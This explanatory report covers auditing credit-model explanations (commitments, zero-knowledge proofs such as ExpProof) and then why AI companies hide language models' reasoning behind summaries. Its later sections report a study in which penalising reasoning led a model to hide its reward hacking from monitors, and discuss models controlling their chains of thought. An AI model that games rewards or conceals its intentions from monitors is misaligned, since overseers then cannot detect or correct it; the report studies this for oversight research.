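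A letter written in concepts is also harder to contradict. Suppose our applicant meets someone with the same debts and payment record who got the loan. If the lender had said that it refuses everyone with such a record, the second person's loan would prove the lender wrong. But the lender said only that these things "counted against" the applicant, and they could have counted against the other person too.

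### Pooling thousands of answers

*Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025), by the privacy group noyb, reports that 2,440 people in Austria requested their data from the credit agency CRIF and received more than 28,000 scores. noyb pooled these scores and found patterns that no participant could have discovered alone. Women averaged 547 points and men 522, and scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age.

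But averages don't show what the formula uses, since men and women may differ in other ways that affect the score. The press release calls age the strongest influence, but in it noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, says that address matters most and age and gender matter little. When noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF in June 2026, it said that the score depends only on age, gender and addresses for about 90 percent of people. These claims come from one side in a lawsuit, and its data come from volunteers.

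Checking the explanations is harder than looking for patterns in the scores. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that describe how a model treats people similar to the recipient. Testing one requires decisions about other people in the same small region, and an outsider has to collect more decisions to find any such people when the region is smaller. The exact four-feature rule for our applicant, for example, covers at most about one applicant in a thousand, so a group that pooled a thousand cases would expect to find at most one other person to test it on.

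With many features, these regions can become so small that checking is practically impossible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users then can't audit explanations, even if an organisation coordinates them. They think the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model. They also warn that an explanation can pass this kind of check and still mislead people in other ways.

### When the explainer has something to lose

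*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that lying is only part of the problem. It distinguishes cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a company can make a biased model's explanations look innocent.

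A bank may not need to cheat to get an explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision usually has many plausible summaries but no single true reason. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, so it can pick the combination it prefers. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. In another test, the explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

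They add that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs its explanations. To find out whether a bank discriminates, the examiner can submit test cases and compare the decisions.

This argument is very strong for complicated models, but weaker for one that adds up six contributions. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to understand directly, though they know of no research that tests this in adversarial situations. The lender in the worked model could still choose between several sensible groupings that led to different letters. An examiner may not need the explanation, but the applicant does, because a test for discrimination won't show them that their file contains someone else's pawn-shop record.

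Explanations can also help an honest audit. *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed in its experiments, but leaves auditing with incorrect explanations to future work.

### Showing the model to an auditor

The simplest remedy is to let an auditor see the model in confidence, much as a lender in the European Union may have to show its secrets to a court. With the worked model's formula and a sample of letters, an auditor could recalculate every contribution in a few minutes and see that the letter leaves out pawn-shop spending.

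Large models are much harder to audit. An auditor with access to the code and training data can rule out tampering with the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues point out that this access doesn't show which of several plausible explanations is correct. Retraining and testing a system that a large team built may also take more staff than a regulator has.

An auditor who can only submit test cases can be misled if the company treats those cases differently from others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than users did.

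A few altered answers can change the result of an audit. If an auditor compares approval rates in two groups, the company must alter at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers to pass. With 200 people in each group and a gap one percentage point over the limit, that is only two answers out of 400. An auditor who secretly knows the right answers to 20 of the 400 would catch this only about 10 percent of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the company answer a much larger set of cases, while cryptography prevents it from learning which ones the auditor will use. It then has to falsify far more answers to hide the same gap, which makes it easier to catch.

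Their method is for fairness audits, but an auditor of explanations should take the same precaution. A lender might write unusually careful letters for cases it knows the auditor will read, so the auditor should choose from letters the lender has already sent.

### Committing to a model in advance

An audit is weak evidence about next month's letters if the lender can change the model once the auditor leaves. A cryptographic commitment helps prevent this. The lender puts its model and a secret random number through a public procedure that produces a short string, then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't find a different model that produces it. Because the example model has only seven numbers, a competitor could otherwise try likely weights until one set produced the same string, and the random number prevents this.

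If a dispute reaches court, the lender can reveal the model and the random number to the judge, who can check that they produce the published string. But this doesn't show that the lender used that model for the refusal. A commitment alone would not have exposed the mismatch between the explanation and the refusal in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Someone also has to recalculate the decision with the committed model, or the lender has to prove that the decision came from it.

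The lender should also commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test cases, which should be fresh and independent of the model and its training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer knows the audit data in advance, its model can pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 percent accuracy and still be less than 30 percent accurate on new cases. Six of the nine certification schemes the paper examines are at least partly vulnerable.

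### Proving the calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the worked model, the lender could prove the statement "I know seven numbers that match the published string, and they give this applicant a score below zero." The lender can always produce a valid proof if the statement is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false. The applicant learns nothing about the seven numbers beyond the truth of the statement.

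Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use such proofs for explanations. Their system explains decisions with LIME and works as follows.

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It can publish the settings for LIME or commit to them too.
2. The applicant submits their data with a random number of their own. The two random numbers together determine the slightly altered versions of the applicant that LIME needs, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
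3. The lender runs the committed model on the applicant and on all the altered versions (300 in the main tests).
4. It fits LIME's linear model to the results and reports the features with the largest weights (five in the tests).
5. It sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that it did all this correctly. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Step 4 is awkward to prove, because the lender has to search for the weights w that minimise

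error(w) = Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

where zᵢ is an altered version of the applicant, f(zᵢ) the model's decision about it, and πᵢ a number that can give closer versions more influence. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, which keeps the explanation short. Yadav and colleagues avoid proving the whole search. The lender instead supplies a second set of numbers, from which a formula calculates a floor that the error of even the best explanation can't go below. If the error of the reported explanation is very close to this floor, no other explanation could be much better.

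The ExpProof experiments used three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. For the networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. The proofs require rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

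Standard LIME can provide little information about an applicant who is far from the approval threshold, because the model makes the same decision about every altered version. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. The comparison below uses the same type of sampling for both methods.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
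|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

If each proof takes 1.17 minutes, a lender that refuses 1,000 people a day would keep one such server (64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory) busy for nearly 20 hours a day. A bank can afford this, and proofs for larger models are improving quickly. The method in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) can prove in five minutes that small changes to an input won't change the prediction of a network with 2.9 million parameters. But proofs about the largest AI models' answers are still far too slow and expensive to produce. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them for this reason.

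### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly, but the explanation can still mislead because LIME only approximates the model. In its tests, Faithful Defense found that LIME's rules were often false.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also train a biased model whose explanations look harmless, and that preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained it. Such proofs exist for some types of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The proof shows that the model came from a particular dataset and training procedure, but not that the dataset was good.

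ExpProof also protects less than the lender in the worked model wants. It keeps the weights secret, but the model's structure is public, the applicant supplies the inputs, and the explanation names features. An applicant who has to submit their pawn-shop spending therefore learns that the lender uses it.

### Proving the step from features to concepts

Nobody seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof that a lender grouped its features into concepts correctly. LIME can translate a model's inputs into more understandable ones before explaining a decision, but Yadav and colleagues leave the inputs as they are. The earlier system in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) calculates Shapley values using secure computation, which lets parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. It also calculates contributions for features rather than concepts.

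For the worked model, a proof about concepts would have to cover at least five things:

1. Before the application, the lender committed to its weights, intercept, threshold and comparison group, to a list assigning each feature to one concept, and to a rule for choosing which concepts to name.
2. The six figures are really this applicant's. Since the applicant doesn't see them all, the credit bureau or bank that supplied them would have to sign them digitally.
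3. The committed model gives a score below the threshold.
4. The contributions add up to the concept totals, and the letter names the concepts that the rule selects, in the right order.
5. No feature outside the named concepts did more than a stated amount of harm.

The fifth would expose the main fault in the original letter. If the limit were 0.5, the lender couldn't produce a valid proof for a letter that names only existing debt and payment record, because pawn-shop spending contributed −0.9. The applicant would then know that the letter left out something important, but not what it was.

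All this takes only a few multiplications, additions and comparisons, so the proof would probably take less computation than one for LIME. A neural network that learns its concepts from examples would require much more work, because the lender would have to prove that the concept scores came from the committed network, and an auditor would have to compare those scores with fresh human labels.

A proof cannot show that a concept is fairly named. If the lender had put pawn-shop spending under "existing debt", the arithmetic would still be correct. Someone has to read the list of features and judge whether an applicant would understand the names as the lender does. The lender could show the list to an auditor in confidence, have the auditor sign the commitment to it, and then send a proof with every letter. Until such proofs exist, the auditor can redo the calculations for a random sample of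 letters. With either approach, the lender must still name a feature when the law requires it.

| Method | Cost | What the lender reveals | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing letters and decisions | Often hundreds or thousands of participants | Nothing beyond the letters and decisions | It can expose a contradiction but can't easily rule one out |
| Auditor who submits test cases | The auditor's time and access to the model | Decisions on the test cases, to the auditor | The model treats the test cases as reported, if the lender doesn't alter its answers |
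| Auditor with full access | Skilled staff, and a new audit whenever the model changes | Everything, but only to the auditor | The letters match the model and the concept names are fair, if the auditor is competent and honest |
| Commitment alone | Almost nothing | A string that means nothing to outsiders | The lender can't later pass off another model as the one it committed to |
| ExpProof | One to five minutes of computing per letter for a small model | The model's structure, its inputs and the features in the explanation | The committed model made the decision, and the lender ran LIME correctly |
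| Proof about concepts (not yet built) | Probably little computing for a six-feature score, plus an audit of the names | The concepts in the letter, and whether a harmful feature is missing | The decision and the named concepts follow from the committed model and list |

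## Language models that show a summary of their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers would like to read it, but so would competitors, so companies that sell AI chatbots have a problem much like the lender's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep this text secret and offer a summary instead. Like a letter written in concepts, the summary outlines the reasoning and leaves out most of the steps.

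### What reasoning text is

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model first writes a working text, often called a chain of thought, and then the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that its Claude models use this text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon whatever fails. The text can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

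Suppose the lender in the worked model gives a chatbot its formula and the applicant's six values, and asks it to check the refusal. The chatbot gets the sign of the instalment loans wrong and calculates a score of −1.7. It then corrects the mistake, gets −1.1 and confirms the refusal. A summary might read, "Added up the contributions and found the score below the threshold." This is true, but it leaves out the mistake and the pawn-shop spending.

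Information can also be lost before the summary is made, because the model's written reasoning may leave out parts of its computation. The chatbot might have agreed mainly because the lender mentioned having already refused the loan, and the arithmetic might have made no difference. Even a perfect summary of the written reasoning wouldn't reveal this.

The credit model doesn't have this problem, because its six contributions are the calculation. A language model's calculation is an enormous number of multiplications inside a network, and the reasoning text is one of the outputs. But the text also affects everything the model writes next, so it is probably better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward.

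### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. ChatGPT users could read only a summary of the reasoning, and developers who paid to use the model in their own software couldn't see the summary either.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's explanation for not showing users o1's full reasoning. OpenAI did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it had not trained to follow its policies. It also considered the user experience, its competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want others to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

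Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to do something wrong. It works only if those signs appear in the text. A company that publishes the reasoning will be tempted to train the model to make it more presentable, which could teach the model to omit those signs.

### What the companies show now

All three companies charge for the full reasoning but return at most a summary. Google's column covers its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

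| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Not returned | Not returned | Not returned |
| Summary | Only if the developer asks for it | Only if the developer asks for it, on newer models | Only if the developer asks for it |
| Further condition | The developer's organisation may have to verify its identity | None stated | None stated |

These rules apply to developers. People who use a developer's app see a summary only if the developer requests one and passes it on.

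Customers may pay for a large amount of text they can't read. In a sample bill in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86 percent, are reasoning.

At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary. The company says summaries preserve the key ideas while "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify in that passage what misuse it means. Some of its newer models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. Developers can also choose to show only progress updates, which are short notes the model writes to tell the person watching what it has just found and what it will do next. Developers receive even these notes as summaries.

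Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* still told customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 to contact their account team. Anthropic's current guide says that no display setting returns the full reasoning.

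OpenAI does show the full reasoning of its gpt-oss model, as a developer points out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. But anyone can download and run that model, so OpenAI couldn't keep the reasoning secret.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Google has measured how often a model engages in reward hacking without mentioning it. Reward hacking means earning a good grade in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that prints the answers a test expects instead of calculating them.

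Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that when a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate as those signs, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious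 words would have thought the model was hacking much less.

In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, not training alone, caused the change. But the first run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to the models Google sells. They also cover only one kind of omission, and a model that mentions every hack could still leave out other things that influenced its answer.

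Monitoring is also less reliable if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats poor control as reassuring, presumably because such a model would find it hard to keep a bad plan out of the text. But this reassurance doesn't apply equally to every model. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. OpenAI uses monitoring alongside other safeguards, such as behavioural testing and automated code review.

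### Does safety require secrecy?

Google's result is a good reason not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, but it isn't directly a reason to hide the reasoning, because a company could publish the text without ever training the model to improve it.

That may be hard to keep up. If customers complained about rude or alarming passages, the company would have a strong commercial reason to train them away. A summary removes much of this pressure, because the company can make the summary presentable and leave the reasoning alone. Anthropic's arrangement fits this approach, since the reasoning model never receives the other model's summary.

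The drawback is that customers can't do the monitoring themselves. If a coding agent cheats on a test, its owner may have to rely on the company that built the model to notice. What the owner can learn from the summary depends on both losses:

share of shortcuts a reader can see = share the model mentions × share of those mentions that the summary keeps

Suppose that summaries keep 80 percent of the mentions. Given the shares Google measured, a reader could see 71 percent of the shortcuts at the start of training (0.888 × 0.8) and 51 percent at the end (0.636 × 0.8). A better summary could raise the second figure to at most 63.6 percent. The company could let an auditor compare the summaries with the full reasoning in confidence, as a lender can show an auditor its formula.

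### What the summary leaves out

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries, and that one summary of a solution to a maths problem contained no mathematics. The difference in length is a poor measure of what a reader loses, because reasoning can be full of repetition and false starts. Leaving out the mathematics is a more serious failure, comparable to a refusal letter that omits one of the two largest factors in the decision.

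The instructions for writing a summary also affect what it leaves out. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) used a language model to summarise the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose full reasoning is public, and asked for "key events and outcomes" in fewer than 100 words. A summary like this would probably leave out the chatbot's wrong score of −1.7, since the chatbot corrected it. Most readers wouldn't need that detail, but a developer testing the chatbot's arithmetic would want to see the error.

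Condensing the reasoning can also make it easier to understand. *ReTrace* (2025) presents a system in which a second language model labels and summarises the reasoning steps, which the user can explore as nested blocks or on a timeline. In a controlled study, people understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort from either display than from the raw text. This is encouraging for summaries, though a company's short summary doesn't let users explore the steps this way.

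A clear summary could still make people trust a wrong answer, as persuasive explanations did in Fan and colleagues' study. The materials for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) include a summary of the reasoning in under 250 words, an argument that the answer is correct, and a list of reasons why it might be correct or incorrect. The list seems the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, because it at least gives them something to check. But a model can write the list without having considered those reasons when it answered, so the list may not reveal much about how the model reached its answer.

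### How much a rival learns from the reasoning

Competitors can train their own models on a language model's output, as they can on a credit model's decisions. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. Reasoning text should be especially valuable for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much a teacher model's reasoning helps student models trained on its records of carrying out tasks on websites. The records contained blocks of reasoning averaging 1,011 characters. Some students received the full blocks, some received truncated blocks, and others received no reasoning. The researchers then measured how often the students completed tasks in WebArena, a standard test for web agents.

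| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed | Difference from no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 41.5% | +7.9 points |
| None | 33.6% | 0 |
| Up to 500 characters per block | 31.0% | −2.6 points |
| Up to 250 characters per block | 26.8% | −6.8 points |

The full reasoning therefore leaked 7.9 points, as leakage was defined for the credit model. Students trained without it still completed a third of the tasks. Hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse but doesn't prevent one, because the teacher's actions are also useful training data.

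More surprisingly, the shortened reasoning was worse than none. The paper attributes this to the student learning to write reasoning that breaks off mid-thought. A summary doesn't break off like this, so these results don't show that summaries would also harm a student.

The same paper has some indirect evidence about summaries. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger budget for reasoning, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student completed only 24.4 percent of tasks. They suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of view and showed a more summarised version. If they are right, a student can learn less from summarised reasoning than from none. But the teacher's other output may also have changed, which could have affected the result.

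A company could also rewrite its model's reasoning to make it less useful to competitors while keeping the information that customers need. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a method for this and a good way to test it. The researchers train some student models on the original reasoning and others on the rewritten version, then compare them on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The students range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the test can show whether the protection depends on the student's size.

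A company could test its summaries in the same way by adding a third set of students trained only on the answers. The gap between this set and the students trained on summaries would show how much the summaries leak. How much better students do with the full reasoning than with summaries would show how much protection the company gains by hiding the rest. If that protection were small, the company would have a weak commercial case for secrecy.

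### Developers' complaints and the companies' replies

Developers use the reasoning to find out why a model fails. If a model misreads an instruction, its reasoning may show where, and the developer can reword the instruction. Google recommends reading its summaries for this purpose, but a summary may leave out the step where the model went wrong. Willison objected to OpenAI's decision in 2024 because interpretability matters to the software he builds.

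Others object to paying for text they can't read, as one commenter does in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, an online discussion about Anthropic's coding tool. Another commenter wonders whether the company wants to prevent copying or to avoid having to answer for text that nobody has checked. Google's guide explains that customers are charged for the full reasoning because the model has to generate it before producing a summary, but that doesn't explain why they can't see it.

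Goedecke, also a developer, accepts that OpenAI may want to keep its models' reasoning secret but criticises how it promotes its newer programming interface, the Responses API. OpenAI presents the interface as faster, simpler and more flexible, while Goedecke argues that it is really a workaround for the secrecy. A model works better if it can use its earlier reasoning, but developers using the older interface can't send that reasoning back because they never receive it. OpenAI and Anthropic now return the reasoning in encrypted form, so developers can pass it back to the model but can't read it.

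Sometimes even the summary is missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complain that OpenAI's o3 model often returned no summary when they had requested a detailed one. OpenAI replied that this was known and expected under some conditions, particularly when the model could use tools. It said it had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3.

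Newer models have had similar faults. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported in 2026 that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 models returned no summary when asked for a concise one. The person who replied on OpenAI's forum found an inconsistency in the documentation, and the fault was referred to OpenAI for investigation. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports that summaries suddenly stopped arriving with responses sent all at once, but still arrived with those sent piece by piece.

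These are individual reports and don't show how often summaries fail. But a developer who keeps summaries as a record of why an agent acted should check that each one has arrived, because the company won't supply the full reasoning if one is missing.
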